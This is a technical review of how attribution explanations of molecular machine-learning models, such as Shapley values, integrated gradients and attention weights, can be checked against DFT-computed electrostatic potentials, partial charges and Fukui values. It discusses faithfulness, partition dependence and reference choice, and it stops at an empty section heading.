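# Checking explanations of molecular machine-learning models against quantum-chemical calculations

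## Attributions, quantum-chemical calculations and the two questions they raise

Chemists use machine-learning models to predict properties of molecules, such as how well a compound dissolves, whether it damages DNA or how strongly it acts on a protein. A trained model turns a description of the molecule into a number, without an explanation. Researchers therefore add an explanation afterwards, most often an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each atom, bond or fragment contributed to one prediction. Some researchers then check the scores against quantities they calculate separately using quantum mechanics, such as the electrostatic potential around the molecule.

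Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, trained models on the measured water solubilities of 1,115 compounds, cut each molecule into fragments and coloured every fragment by the sign of its contribution to the predicted solubility. Hydroxyl groups and amides made positive contributions, while aromatic rings and hydrocarbon chains made negative ones. A four-carbon chain lowered the prediction more on average than a three-carbon one. These results fit the chemist's rule that like dissolves like, but they also raise the question of how to check whether the colours are right.

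The obvious way to check attributions is to compare them with textbook chemistry, as Roth does. But other attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction. When Roth applied SHAP, a popular attribution method, to the same solubility model, the scores varied sharply between atoms of a single functional group, and some aromatic surroundings got a positive average score. Lamens and Bajorath (2026) show a starker case in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*. They ran two variants of SHAP on one network's correct prediction for one active compound. One variant scored a ring as supporting the prediction, and the other scored the same ring as opposing it.

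### Graph neural networks

Most of the models in this field are graph neural networks. They treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds (or short distances) as edges. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the description that people now use for the whole family. Each atom v starts with a list of numbers h(v). In Roth's network the list holds the element, the formal charge, the number of attached hydrogens, ring membership and a few similar facts. The network then updates the lists in rounds:

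m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over the neighbours w of atom v

new h(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here e(v,w) describes the bond between v and w, and M and U are learned functions. The sum m(v) is the "message" that reaches atom v. After the last round, a pooling step, also called the readout, combines the lists of all atoms into one prediction. This step must give the same result regardless of the order of the atoms, so it is often a sum or a mean.

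Roth's network uses three rounds of message passing, so the numbers at one atom depend on atoms up to three bonds away. This matters for explanations because a high activation at a carbon may reflect an oxygen two bonds away.

Some readouts run each atom's final list through a small network and add up the results. Such a model computes one number per atom, although it isn't trained on those numbers directly. Researchers also compare these latent quantities with quantum-chemical calculations.

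### Attribution methods

*Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) defines an attribution technique as a function that takes a molecular graph and a trained model and returns one real number per atom. Many functions fit this definition, and the table gives the main ones. F(x) is the prediction for molecule x, xᵢ is the features of atom i, and x′ is a baseline input that represents "nothing there". For Shapley values, v(S) is the prediction with only the parts in the set S present, s is the number of parts in S, and n is the number of parts in the molecule.

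| Method | Score of part i | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | F(x) − F(x without i) | The prediction for the whole molecule minus the prediction with part i hidden |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ | The slope of the prediction in the atom's features, times those features |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | The average slope on the straight path from baseline to molecule, times the change in the features |
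| Class activation maps (CAM) | Σₖ wₖ · aₖ(i) | The activation of each last-layer unit k at atom i, times that unit's weight in the output, summed over units |
| Shapley values | Σ over sets S without i of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)] | The average change on adding part i, over all orders of assembling the molecule |

Masking is the easiest method to understand, but it requires choosing how to hide an atom. Amara and colleagues set the atom's features to zero in their graph networks. For their random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, they replaced the atom with a type that never occurs in the data. In both cases the model gets an input unlike anything in its training set, so its output may be odd.

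Gradient times input uses only the slope at the molecule itself, so an important atom can score near zero if the prediction has levelled off there. Integrated gradients avoid this by following the prediction all the way from the baseline to the molecule. For that baseline, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, set every atom and atom-pair feature to zero. If the integral is computed exactly, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, programs approximate it with a finite number of steps, and using fewer steps is faster but less accurate. *MolLedger* (2026), a study of models for how the body takes up and clears drugs, used 256 steps.

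CAM works only where the network pools the atoms' activations and then applies a linear output layer. If the pooling is a sum, the prediction is exactly a constant plus the sum of the CAM scores. However, each atom's activations already include information from its neighbours, so its score does not reflect that atom alone. The related method Grad-CAM uses gradients instead of the fixed output weights, so it also works with other network designs.

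Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. With n parts there are 2ⁿ subsets to evaluate, so SHAP usually approximates the values, although its variant for decision trees, TreeSHAP, can compute them exactly. Roth avoids the approximation by scoring fragments, of which a drug-like molecule usually has fewer than ten. The values add up to the model's prediction for the molecule minus its prediction for an empty molecule. No such substance exists, but Roth's random forest predicts −1.06 for it on the logarithmic solubility scale. Setting that value to 0 instead gave fragment scores that had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones.

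Masking and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Suppose a model of an invented molecule with two fragments, A and B, predicts −1.0 for the empty input, 0.0 with A alone, −2.0 with B alone and −0.5 with both. Masking gives A a score of −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5 and B a score of −0.5 − 0.0 = −0.5. The Shapley value of A is the average of 1.0 (adding A first) and 1.5 (adding it second), which is 1.25, and that of B is −0.75. The scores differ because A raises the prediction more when B is present, and the two methods divide this interaction differently. An attribution may therefore fail to match a physical quantity because of the attribution formula rather than a fault in the model.

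People also read attention weights as explanations. In a graph attention network, each atom assigns its neighbours positive weights that add up to one, and these weights scale the neighbours' messages. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues turned the weights into atom scores by splitting each edge's weight equally between its two atoms. LigandFormer, described in *MolLedger*, averages the attention that each atom receives. Attention weights are appealing as explanations because the model already computes them and uses them to make its prediction.

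An attention weight sets only how much of a message gets in, not what the message contains or what later layers do with it. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot distinguish a helpful atom from a harmful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recounts the dispute in language processing over whether attention explains a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace looked for different attention patterns that led to similar decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised that test and trained models that imitate the original's predictions while giving different explanations, but still found that some attention patterns carry useful information. For molecules, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that attention did poorly as an attribution method, though they tried only one way of extracting it. Lamens and Bajorath list high variance and weak correlation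 with other methods among its drawbacks.

### Density functional theory

The other half of the comparison usually comes from density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for computing a molecule's electron density and energy. The user supplies the elements and positions of the nuclei and the number of electrons. Capelle explains in *A Bird's-Eye View of Density-Functional Theory* that the density is convenient to work with because it depends on only three coordinates, while the wave function, the full quantum description of N electrons, depends on 3N. With 20 grid points per coordinate, storing the wave function of ten electrons takes about 10³⁵ times as much space as storing their density. Yet Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the density of the lowest-energy state determines everything else about that state.

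A program starts from a guess at the electron density, calculates the resulting potential for an electron, solves for one-electron functions called orbitals, builds a new density from them, and repeats until the density and energy converge. The result is a density spread over the whole molecule and one total energy. Getting a number for each atom from either requires a further rule.

DFT would be exact if anyone knew the exchange-correlation functional, the part of the energy that covers the subtler quantum interactions between electrons, but in practice it has to be approximated. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, count hundreds of approximations and put the usual target for reliable prediction at errors below about 1 kcal/mol. Their machine-learned functional, Skala, has an error of 2.8 kcal/mol on a broad benchmark, lower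 than the best functionals of the widely used "hybrid" type. Laczkó, Pápai and Nagy (2025), in *Understanding DFT Uncertainties for More Reliable Reactivity Predictions*, found that modern, widely trusted functionals differed by 8 to 13 kcal/mol on a few organic reactions. Those differences are in reaction energies and barriers, so they don't carry over directly to other properties, such as the electrostatic potential around a stable molecule.

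The other approximation is the basis set, a finite set of functions centred on the atoms. The program builds each orbital as a weighted sum of these functions (*Learning Equivariant Non-Local Electron Density Functionals*, 2024). A small set cannot reproduce every shape the orbitals should have, and a large set takes longer to compute. The benchmark *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* mostly uses a large set called def2-QZVPPD to keep this error small while keeping the computing time manageable. Researchers write the two choices together, as in B3LYP/def2-QZVPPD, with the functional before the slash and the basis set after it.

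Computing time also explains why molecular machine-learning models and quantum-chemical calculations are so often used together. Gilmer and colleagues reported that a DFT calculation took about an hour on one processor core for a molecule with nine atoms besides hydrogen, and they trained networks that imitate DFT in a tiny fraction of that time. Such models learn from labels that are themselves DFT results.

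### Faithfulness, physical correctness and plausibility

The solubility map colours the hydroxyl group as helpful. This raises two questions. The first is whether the colour reflects what the model computes, which is usually called the faithfulness of the explanation. The second is whether the model's rule matches the physics of dissolving, which is the physical correctness of the model.

The two questions can easily have different answers. Suppose every soluble molecule in a training set happens to carry both a hydroxyl group and a chlorine atom, and the model uses the chlorine to predict solubility. Such a pattern, which gives right predictions for a wrong reason, is called a shortcut. A faithful attribution would colour the chlorine, and a chemist would correctly object that the model has the chemistry wrong. An unfaithful attribution might colour the hydroxyl group, which would match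 the physics very well but misrepresent how the model makes its predictions.

*A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* (Wellawatte, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two ideas in its list of attributes for judging explanations. An explanation is "correct" if it agrees with the known or supposed physical mechanism and "faithful" if it agrees with the black-box model. The list is useful, but it treats correctness as a property of the explanation. In the chlorine case, the hydroxyl-coloured map would count as correct even though the model was wrong, so it seems safer to ask whether the model itself is correct.

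The inputs to a quantum-chemical calculation are nuclei, positions, electrons, a functional and a basis set, but not the trained model. The result is therefore the same whether the network has learned electrostatics or has learned to detect chlorine. This holds even where DFT supplied the training labels, because the calculation then determines what the model should output but not how the model computes it. Comparing an attribution with the calculation thus bears on the attribution's faithfulness only indirectly, through some further premise about what the model has learned.

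Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues state such a premise explicitly. They trained networks to reproduce the Crippen model of logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between water and octanol. The Crippen model gives every type of atom a fixed weight, and they took those weights as the correct attributions. They acknowledge that a network could reach the same values in another way, but think its accuracy suggests otherwise. That may well be fair for a simple sum over atoms, but it does not hold in general. McCloskey and colleagues labelled molecules by rules of their own, such as "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring", and trained networks that classified unseen molecules almost perfectly. Small edits that kept a molecule within the rule could still flip the prediction, so the networks had learned something other than the rule. *WOMBAT* (2026) does not need the premise, because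 its models are built by hand to detect chosen fragments and the relevant atoms follow from the construction.

Plausibility, a third property, is the degree to which an explanation fits what experts in the field expect, and it is the easiest to mistake for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, argued for keeping the two apart. They credit earlier authors with the definitions, in which plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

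Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but the highlights don't show how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness, which is one of five guidelines in their paper. Another is that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation, since people who could judge it would already understand the model. Evaluations should not use human-provided "gold" labels either, because these encode what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, since hardly any method would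 pass an all-or-nothing test.

The value of a DFT result does not depend on anyone's opinion, which is an advantage over asking chemists whether a heatmap looks sensible. But the result serves the same role as a gold label, because it describes what the prediction ought to depend on.

Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the model. In one molecule, Roth's network for mutagenicity gave a small positive score to a phenyl group, which chemists don't generally count among the DNA-damaging groups. A plausibility test would count that score against the explanation. But when Roth replaced the phenyl group with other fragments, the predicted probability of mutagenicity tended to fall from its original 0.94, as the positive score would suggest. This test does involve running the model, but it is imperfect because Roth chose replacements that had negative average scores.

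### Attribution AUC

The most common measure for these comparisons is the attribution AUC, which McCloskey and colleagues proposed. Once someone has labeled each atom as relevant or irrelevant, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant atom scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a molecule has five atoms. The two relevant ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three irrelevant ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant atom. The relevant atom scores higher in every pair except the one with scores 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

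The AUC depends only on the order of the atoms' scores. In a worked example from McCloskey and colleagues, the six atoms of a phenyl ring score between 0.29 and 0.07 and no other atom scores above 0.03. The AUC is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the lowest ring atom scored 0.031. When a molecule contains several copies of the relevant fragment, they try every combination of copies as the right answer and keep the best result, which is rather lenient. The AUC is undefined for a molecule with no relevant atoms, so *WOMBAT* instead checks whether any atom's score is a statistical outlier.

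A low attribution AUC can mean that the attribution method represented the network incorrectly or that the network learned a different rule from the intended one. The AUC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. For the rule with the amine, the ether and the phenyl ring, one of the networks had an attribution AUC of 0.7, although its predictions were nearly perfect. Tests with the edited molecules showed that this network had learned a different rule.

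The measure also needs a yes-or-no label for every atom, which physics seldom provides. Charges and potentials vary continuously, so a researcher must either choose a cut-off or compare rankings, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did for logP using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

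## Which physical quantities can be compared with an explanation

A researcher must first choose a physical reference, an independently computed quantity to compare with the explanation. The nuclei and electrons alone determine some candidates: the electron density, the electrostatic potential, the total energy and the dipole moment, which measures the separation of positive and negative charge. Two programs that solve the same equations for the same structure will give the same values for all of these. Partial charges, atomic energies and condensed Fukui values also require a partition, a rule for dividing a property of the whole molecule among its atoms, and different rules give different values.

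Comparing attributions with physical quantities is awkward because attributions are scores for atoms or fragments, and the quantities most like them depend on how the molecule is partitioned.

### Electrostatic potential

At a point r near the molecule, the electrostatic potential is

V(r) = Σ Z_A / |R_A − r| − ∫ ρ(r′) / |r′ − r| dr′

in atomic units. Z_A and R_A are the charge and position of nucleus A, the sum runs over all nuclei, and ρ is the electron density. The nuclei repel a positive test charge and the electrons attract it, so V is positive where the first term is larger and negative where the second is. It is typically negative beside the lone pairs of a carbonyl oxygen and positive beside the hydrogen of a hydroxyl group. Water forms hydrogen bonds at both places.

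For a single charge q at distance R, the formula reduces to V = 332 q/R, in kcal/mol per unit of test charge, with q in elementary charges (e) and R in ångström. A charge of 0.1 e therefore produces about 10 kcal/mol at 3.3 Å, roughly the distance at which neighbouring molecules touch. This is large compared with the 1.4 kcal/mol that corresponds to a tenfold change in solubility at room temperature. In a neutral molecule, however, positive and negative charges partly cancel. If a charge of +0.1 e lies 1.2 Å behind a charge of −0.1 e, the potential at the same point is −2.7 kcal/mol instead of −10. The potential beside an atom therefore also depends on the atom's neighbours, so a map of the potential can't be converted directly into scores for atoms.

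One way to get a number per atom is to evaluate V at the atom's nucleus, leaving out that nucleus's own term. *Electrostatic Potential at Nuclei vs. Atomic Charges as Descriptors of Hydrogen-Bond Basicity* (Atanasov, Cheshmedzhieva and colleagues, 2026) compares this value with measured pK_HB for ketones, ethers, nitriles and pyridines. The more readily a molecule accepts a hydrogen bond, the higher its pK_HB. Within each class, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99. Partial charges correlated almost as well with pK_HB for the ketones, but the correlation was only 0.71 to 0.75 for the ethers, even after the researchers excluded the crowded ethers and the crown ethers.

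However, the correlation holds only within a class. Pyridine accepts hydrogen bonds more readily than acetonitrile (pK_HB of 1.86 against 0.91), yet the potential at its nitrogen is less negative (−18.396 against −18.416 atomic units). This descriptor is therefore unreliable for checking attribution maps, which usually compare different functional groups within one molecule. The potential depends even more on the element. Most of its value comes from the atom's own electrons, so every oxygen in the study falls between −22.28 and −22.40 and every nitrogen between −18.36 and −18.46. Ranking a molecule's atoms by the potential at their nuclei would therefore mostly sort them by element.

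### Partial charges

The partial charge of an atom is its nuclear charge minus the number of electrons assigned to it. The difficulty is in the assigning.

Mulliken's rule uses the basis functions to divide electrons among atoms. Suppose an orbital combines a function on atom A, with coefficient 0.8, and a function on atom B, with coefficient 0.4, and the overlap between the two functions is 0.3125. The squares of the coefficients put 0.64 of an electron on A and 0.16 on B. The remaining 0.20 comes from the overlap (2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3125). Mulliken's rule gives half of that to each atom, so A's share of the orbital is 0.74. A variant by Bickelhaupt, which Cho, Sylvetsky and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Atomic Partial Charges Arboretum*, splits the overlap in proportion to the squares, so A's share is 0.80. With two electrons in the orbital, the charge on A differs by 0.12 e between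 the two rules, although the electron density is the same.

A worse problem with Mulliken charges is that they don't converge as the basis set improves. *On the sensitivity of computed partial charges toward basis set* (Mehta and Martin, 2023) repeats a textbook example by Frank Jensen. You can describe water well with many basis functions on the oxygen and none on the hydrogens, and Mulliken's rule then gives charges of −2 on oxygen and +1 on each hydrogen. An equally good description with all the functions on the hydrogens gives +8 on oxygen and −4 on each hydrogen.

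Hirshfeld's rule avoids basis functions. It divides the density at every point in proportion to the densities that the free, neutral atoms would have there:

q_A = Z_A − ∫ w_A(r) ρ(r) dr, with w_A(r) = ρ⁰_A(r) / Σ_B ρ⁰_B(r)

Here ρ⁰_A is the density of the free atom A, placed where A is in the molecule. Hirshfeld charges tend to be small.

The third common approach is to fit the charges to the potential. The program computes V on a grid of points r_k around the molecule and finds the point charges that best reproduce it by minimising Σ_k [V(r_k) − Σ_A q_A / |r_k − R_A|]². The fitted charges describe well what a neighbouring molecule would encounter, but the method is less good at determining the charge of an atom deep inside the molecule, since changing that charge barely affects the potential outside.

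The table gives some charges from Atanasov and colleagues, who used the same functional and basis set throughout. CM5 corrects Hirshfeld charges to give better dipole moments. NPA (natural population analysis) divides the electrons among orbitals that resemble those of free atoms.

| Atom | Hirshfeld | CM5 | NPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen in acetone | −0.280 | −0.332 | −0.550 |
| Nitrogen in acetonitrile | −0.259 | −0.385 | −0.366 |
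| Nitrogen in pyridine | −0.175 | −0.370 | −0.425 |
| Oxygen in diethyl ether | −0.170 | −0.274 | −0.504 |

The charge on acetone's oxygen nearly doubles between the first column and the last. Hirshfeld and NPA both rank this atom first, but they rank the other three in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau between the two columns is 0. If these groups were in one molecule with the same charges, an attribution that matched the Hirshfeld ranking perfectly would appear unrelated to the NPA ranking.

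Four atoms are a small sample, but the results are similar for a larger one. Cho and colleagues calculated about two dozen kinds of charge for 2,125 molecules. The squared correlation (R²) was 0.67 between Hirshfeld charges and charges fitted to the electrostatic potential. It was 0.48 between the fitted charges and those from QTAIM, which divides the electron density into separate cells. Some pairs agreed closely, such as NPA and a stabilised version of Mulliken (0.98), so confirming a result with both of those adds little.

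The choice of partition usually affects atomic charges much more than the choice of DFT method. Mehta and Martin compared NPA charges from DFT for about 150 small molecules with charges from CCSD(T), a far more accurate and computationally demanding method. The typical difference was 0.016 e for the functional B3LYP and 0.023 e for PBE0. By comparison, switching from Hirshfeld to NPA changes the charge on the oxygen in acetone by 0.27 e.

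Some theorists conclude that partial charges are purely mental constructs. Cho and colleagues instead call them proxies for an underlying "ionicity" that nobody can measure directly, just as income per head is a proxy for the standard of living. This view seems about right, and it suggests that a match between an explanation and one kind of charge is weak evidence until other kinds give the same result.

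Measuring atomic charges doesn't remove their dependence on how electrons are divided among atoms. Mahmoudi, Gruene and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental determination of partial charges with electron diffraction*, describe each atom in a crystal as a mixture of its neutral and ionic forms and fit the proportion to the diffraction data. This mixture is a sort of partition. With an earlier formula for the ionic form, one oxygen in tyrosine could come out positive or negative depending on which ion the researchers used. The measured charges correlated at about 0.8 with several kinds of charge computed from the electron density, but at only about 0.5 with charges fitted to the electrostatic potential.

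### Fukui functions and atomic energies

Partial charges describe a molecule that isn't reacting, but chemists studying reactions often want to know which atoms gain or lose electrons most easily. The Fukui function, f(r) = ∂ρ(r)/∂N, is the change in the electron density ρ at each point r as the number of electrons N changes, with the nuclei held still.

Since N changes in whole steps, programs use finite differences. Fu and Lin (2017), in *Predicting the Metabolic Sites by Flavin-Containing Monooxygenase on Drug Molecules*, give the version condensed to atoms, where P_A(N) is the number of electrons on atom A when the molecule has N electrons:

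f⁺_A = P_A(N+1) − P_A(N), for attack by a species that donates electrons

f⁻_A = P_A(N) − P_A(N−1), for attack by a species that accepts electrons

f⁰_A = ½ [P_A(N+1) − P_A(N−1)], for attack by a radical

Computing the condensed values takes three calculations at one geometry, and each set of values adds up to 1 over the molecule. Unlike f(r), the condensed values require a partition of the molecule into atoms, because P_A comes from partial charges. Notation also differs between papers. Faria, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Reactivity of TiO2n, n = 1–10, Clusters*, write the same differences with "gross atomic charge" in place of the number of electrons, which would reverse the sign if taken literally.

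Spiegel (2022) warns in *Current Trends in Computational Quantum Chemistry Studies on Antioxidant Radical Scavenging Activity* that condensed Fukui values depend heavily on how electron density is partitioned among atoms, and can even be negative. He notes that some researchers recommend Hirshfeld charges because the resulting values correlate well with the expected ones. This is a questionable reason for choosing a partition when checking an explanation, because it makes the comparison partly a test of whether the explanation is plausible to experts.

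A total energy can also be divided in more than one way. Eriksen (2020), in *Mean-Field Density Matrix Decompositions*, splits the total DFT energy into atomic parts by weighting each orbital's contribution according to its share on each atom, or into bond parts by leaving the orbitals whole. In both cases, the parts add up exactly to the total. Mixing the occupied orbitals with each other leaves this total unchanged but changes the contributions of the individual orbitals. With localised orbitals, the bond version for benzene follows the usual drawing of alternating single and double bonds, although all six carbon–carbon bonds are equal. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the shares are the only possible ones, including for atomic shares inside a trained network.

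### Conditions for a meaningful comparison

The reference quantity has to be relevant to the property that the model predicts. To dissolve, a molecule must leave its crystal and enter the water, so the free energy of solution is the sum of a crystal term and a hydration term. The electrostatic potential helps explain part of the hydration term, because it shows how polar the molecule is and where water can form hydrogen bonds. It gives no information about the energy of leaving the crystal. For example, some compounds crystallise in two forms with different solubilities, but the potential of the isolated molecule is the same for both.

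The potential also omits the energy needed to make room for the molecule in the water. The potential is weak around hydrocarbon chains, so a comparison with it could neither confirm nor refute the stronger effect of longer chains in Roth's solubility model. A model might also correctly learn that flat, rigid molecules pack well and dissolve poorly. A faithful attribution would then give such a molecule's rings strongly negative scores that the potential doesn't account for.

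Fukui values are a poor reference for solubility, because dissolving doesn't normally add or remove electrons. They suit metabolism better, but still describe only part of the process. Fu and Lin studied an enzyme that oxidises nitrogen and sulfur atoms in drugs. In benzydamine, the enzyme attacks a nitrogen with an f⁻ of 0.050, although another nitrogen has a slightly higher value of 0.051. In voriconazole, it attacks a nitrogen with a value of 0.042 rather than one with 0.067. Alvameline has a nitrogen with a value of 0.133, but the enzyme doesn't oxidise the drug at all. The fit between the molecule and the enzyme presumably matters too. For voriconazole, an attribution that disagrees with the Fukui ranking might therefore be more accurate than one that agrees with it.

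The explanation and the physical quantity must also have the same resolution. Comparing the electrostatic potential on a molecule's surface with atom scores requires assigning each part of the surface to an atom and choosing how to summarize the values there, for example by their average or minimum. A bromine atom on a benzene ring often has a positive cap at its tip and a negative belt around its side, which partly cancel in an average. The comparison of the fragment-based network FragNet with potential maps in the next section also involves such a mapping.

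Many graph networks, including Roth's, treat hydrogens as a feature of the atom they are attached to. In crystals of tyrosine, Mahmoudi and colleagues measured −0.46 e on the nitrogen of the charged amino group and +0.39, +0.32 and +0.19 e on its three hydrogens. The nitrogen alone is negative, but the whole group has a charge of +0.44 e. If the network's "nitrogen" includes the hydrogens, comparing its score with the charge of the nitrogen alone means using a charge with the wrong sign.

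The sign of the physical quantity must also correspond to the sign of the attribution. Negative potential around a carbonyl oxygen and positive potential around a hydroxyl hydrogen both help a molecule dissolve in water, so both can have positive attributions in a model of solubility. The correlation between attributions and signed potential could therefore be close to zero even if the model has learned polarity. The magnitude of the potential would be a better choice here, and the researcher should decide to use it before looking at the attributions.

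The potential and the attribution also have different zero points. The potential is zero infinitely far from the molecule, while an attribution is zero when a part makes no difference relative to the chosen baseline. A masked atom has no physical counterpart. Quantum mechanics can describe ethanol, but not ethanol with its oxygen hidden, and deleting the oxygen while keeping everything else in place would leave fragments with broken bonds. A fairer comparison is to replace the hydroxyl group with hydrogen, which gives ethane, and compute the change in both the model's prediction and the quantum-chemical result. This compares two real molecules, but it measures the effect of a replacement, which may differ from the masking contribution.

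Many models take a flat graph as input, so their prediction and attribution are the same for every conformer (every shape the molecule can take by rotating about its bonds). A DFT calculation needs one particular shape. *Revealing Intra- and Intermolecular Interactions Determining Physico-Chemical Features* reports that an oxygen in quinolone carboxylic acids has a lower charge in the closed form, where it accepts an internal hydrogen bond, than in the open form. The attribution of a flat-graph model can't show this difference. A reasonable remedy is to average the DFT values over the conformers, weighting each by exp(−G/RT), where G is its free energy, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, a conformer that is 1 kcal/mol less stable than another gets a little under a fifth of its weight.

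Some changes of geometry matter less. *Structure and charge analysis of a cyclic aluminium hydride* found that using the crystal coordinates instead of the optimised structure changed the charges by only about 0.01 e. The surroundings can have a larger effect. One carboxylate oxygen of histidine had a charge of −0.24 e in one of the crystals that Mahmoudi and colleagues measured and +0.10 e in another.

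For solubility, the appropriate surroundings are water at the pH of the measurement. Programs often approximate the solvent as a uniform medium, but Spiegel points out that this leaves out the hydrogen bonds between the molecule and the solvent, which are of interest here. The protonation state matters even more. If an acid loses its proton in water and the calculation uses the neutral form, the charge is off by about one elementary charge, which corresponds to about 100 kcal/mol at 3.3 Å before any screening by the water.

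A reference also isn't independent if the model received it as an input. Fu and Lin feed Fukui values and charges to their classifier, together with a description of each atom's surroundings. If an explanation of that classifier highlighted atoms with high Fukui values, it might show that the classifier uses the feature, but it wouldn't show that the classifier had learned any chemistry. Independence is less clear-cut when the reference comes from the calculation that produced the training labels. The comparison can still be useful, for example to check whether a network trained on energies forms sensible charges, but readers need to know about the connection.

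Finally, the result should hold when the functional or basis set changes. *Synthesis, experimental and computational studies on the anti-corrosion performance* gives Fukui indices for compounds that protect steel from acid. For one of them, B3LYP puts the preferred site for nucleophilic attack on carbon 6 in the gas phase and on carbon 15 in the acid solution, while M06-2X puts it on carbon 6 in both. The indices rest on Mulliken charges, which may partly explain the disagreement, since *Non-covalent interactions from a Quantum Chemical Topology perspective* mentions that such charges can change sign with the basis set. Better partitions can also be sensitive to the basis set. Mehta and Martin note that in molecules such as SO₃, adding one type of basis function can shift the NPA charge of the central atom by as much as 0.3 e.

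It makes sense to vary the charge partition at the same time. Outside machine learning, for example, *Rethinking the Nature and Extent of Inductive Effects in Organic Compounds* (2026) reaches the same conclusions with NPA, Hirshfeld and CM5 charges and reports the data for all three. With two dozen kinds of charge available, someone who tries many and reports only the best match will probably find a decent match by luck.

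### Different drawings of the same molecule

The attribution is uncertain too, because it can change even when the molecule stays the same. Chemists draw a nitro group either with a positive nitrogen and a negative oxygen or with two nitrogen-oxygen double bonds. The two drawings give a graph network different formal charges and bond types as inputs. A DFT calculation doesn't use the drawing, so its result is the same for both.

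Guidotti and Puglioli (2026), in *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants*, measured how much attributions differ between drawings of the same molecule. They took 10,000 pairs of drawings with the same International Chemical Identifier (InChI), a standard text code designed to be identical for all drawings of a molecule. They computed attributions with integrated gradients and compared the rankings of the atoms using Kendall's tau. For a network with attention that predicts activity against HIV, the median tau was 0.68, and for a tenth of the pairs it was 0.35 or lower. The rankings agreed much more closely for a network of the same type trained on toxicity in clinical trials, with a median of 0.95.

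When two rankings of the same atoms differ, their average agreement with any physical reference is limited. If the tau between them is 0.68, they order 16% of the atom pairs differently. For each of those pairs, at least one of the rankings must disagree with the reference, so their average tau with it can't exceed (1 + 0.68)/2 = 0.84.

To solve this, Guidotti and Puglioli compute the atom and bond features after a series of steps modelled on the InChI rules. These steps put formal charges in standard places, disconnect metals and remove hydrogens that can move between atoms. Equivalent drawings then nearly always produce the same input, and the median tau rises to 1.00. On alternative drawings of molecules from the solubility dataset ESOL, the new features also reduced the attention network's typical error to 0.35, from 0.59 with the standard features. A simpler network's error fell from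 0.83 to 0.70, but this difference was within the statistical noise.

The size of the problem in ordinary datasets is harder to judge. The pairs come from the million PubChem entries whose molecules have the most alternative drawings, so they are probably worse than average. Some "equivalent" drawings also differ in more than notation. Two tautomers have a hydrogen on different atoms, and in a zwitterion a proton has moved from an acid group to an amine. InChI sensibly treats these as one substance for database purposes, but in DFT they are different structures with different potentials. A model with the new features has no information about where the mobile hydrogen is, so comparing its attributions with the potential would require choosing a tautomer or averaging over several.

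Attributions can be consistent and still wrong, as Guidotti and Puglioli acknowledge, but consistency is easy to check. Before comparing an attribution with a DFT result, one can redraw each molecule in a few ways that leave all the atoms in place and see how much the attribution scores change.

### Choosing a reference

The table lists the main options.

| Physical reference | Properties it suits | Explanation to compare it with | Main hazard |
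| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electron density | Properties that follow from the charge distribution | A density predicted by the model | Any score per atom requires a partition |
| Electrostatic potential on a surface | Hydrogen bonding, polarity, part of the hydration term in solubility | Atom or fragment scores, with a stated mapping from the surface | Positive and negative regions may both raise the prediction |
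| Potential at a nucleus | Hydrogen-bond strength within a class of compounds | Scores of the same type of atom across related molecules | Within one molecule it mostly sorts atoms by element |
| Dipole moment | Overall polarity | A dipole computed from the model's latent charges | Many different sets of charges give the same dipole |
| Partial charges | Polarity, electrostatic interactions | Atom scores or latent charges | The ranking can change with the partition |
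| Condensed Fukui values | Reactions in which atoms gain or lose electrons | Atom scores | Dependence on the partition, and negative values |
| Share of an orbital on an atom | Ionisation, electron transfer, absorption of light | Atom scores | The split of the overlap is a convention |
| Change in total energy | Stability, reaction energies | The effect of replacing one fragment by another | A masked fragment is not a physical state |
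| Atomic or bond energies | Stability | Atom or bond scores, or latent energies | The total is fixed but the shares are not |

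## Explanations compared with electrostatic potentials computed afterwards

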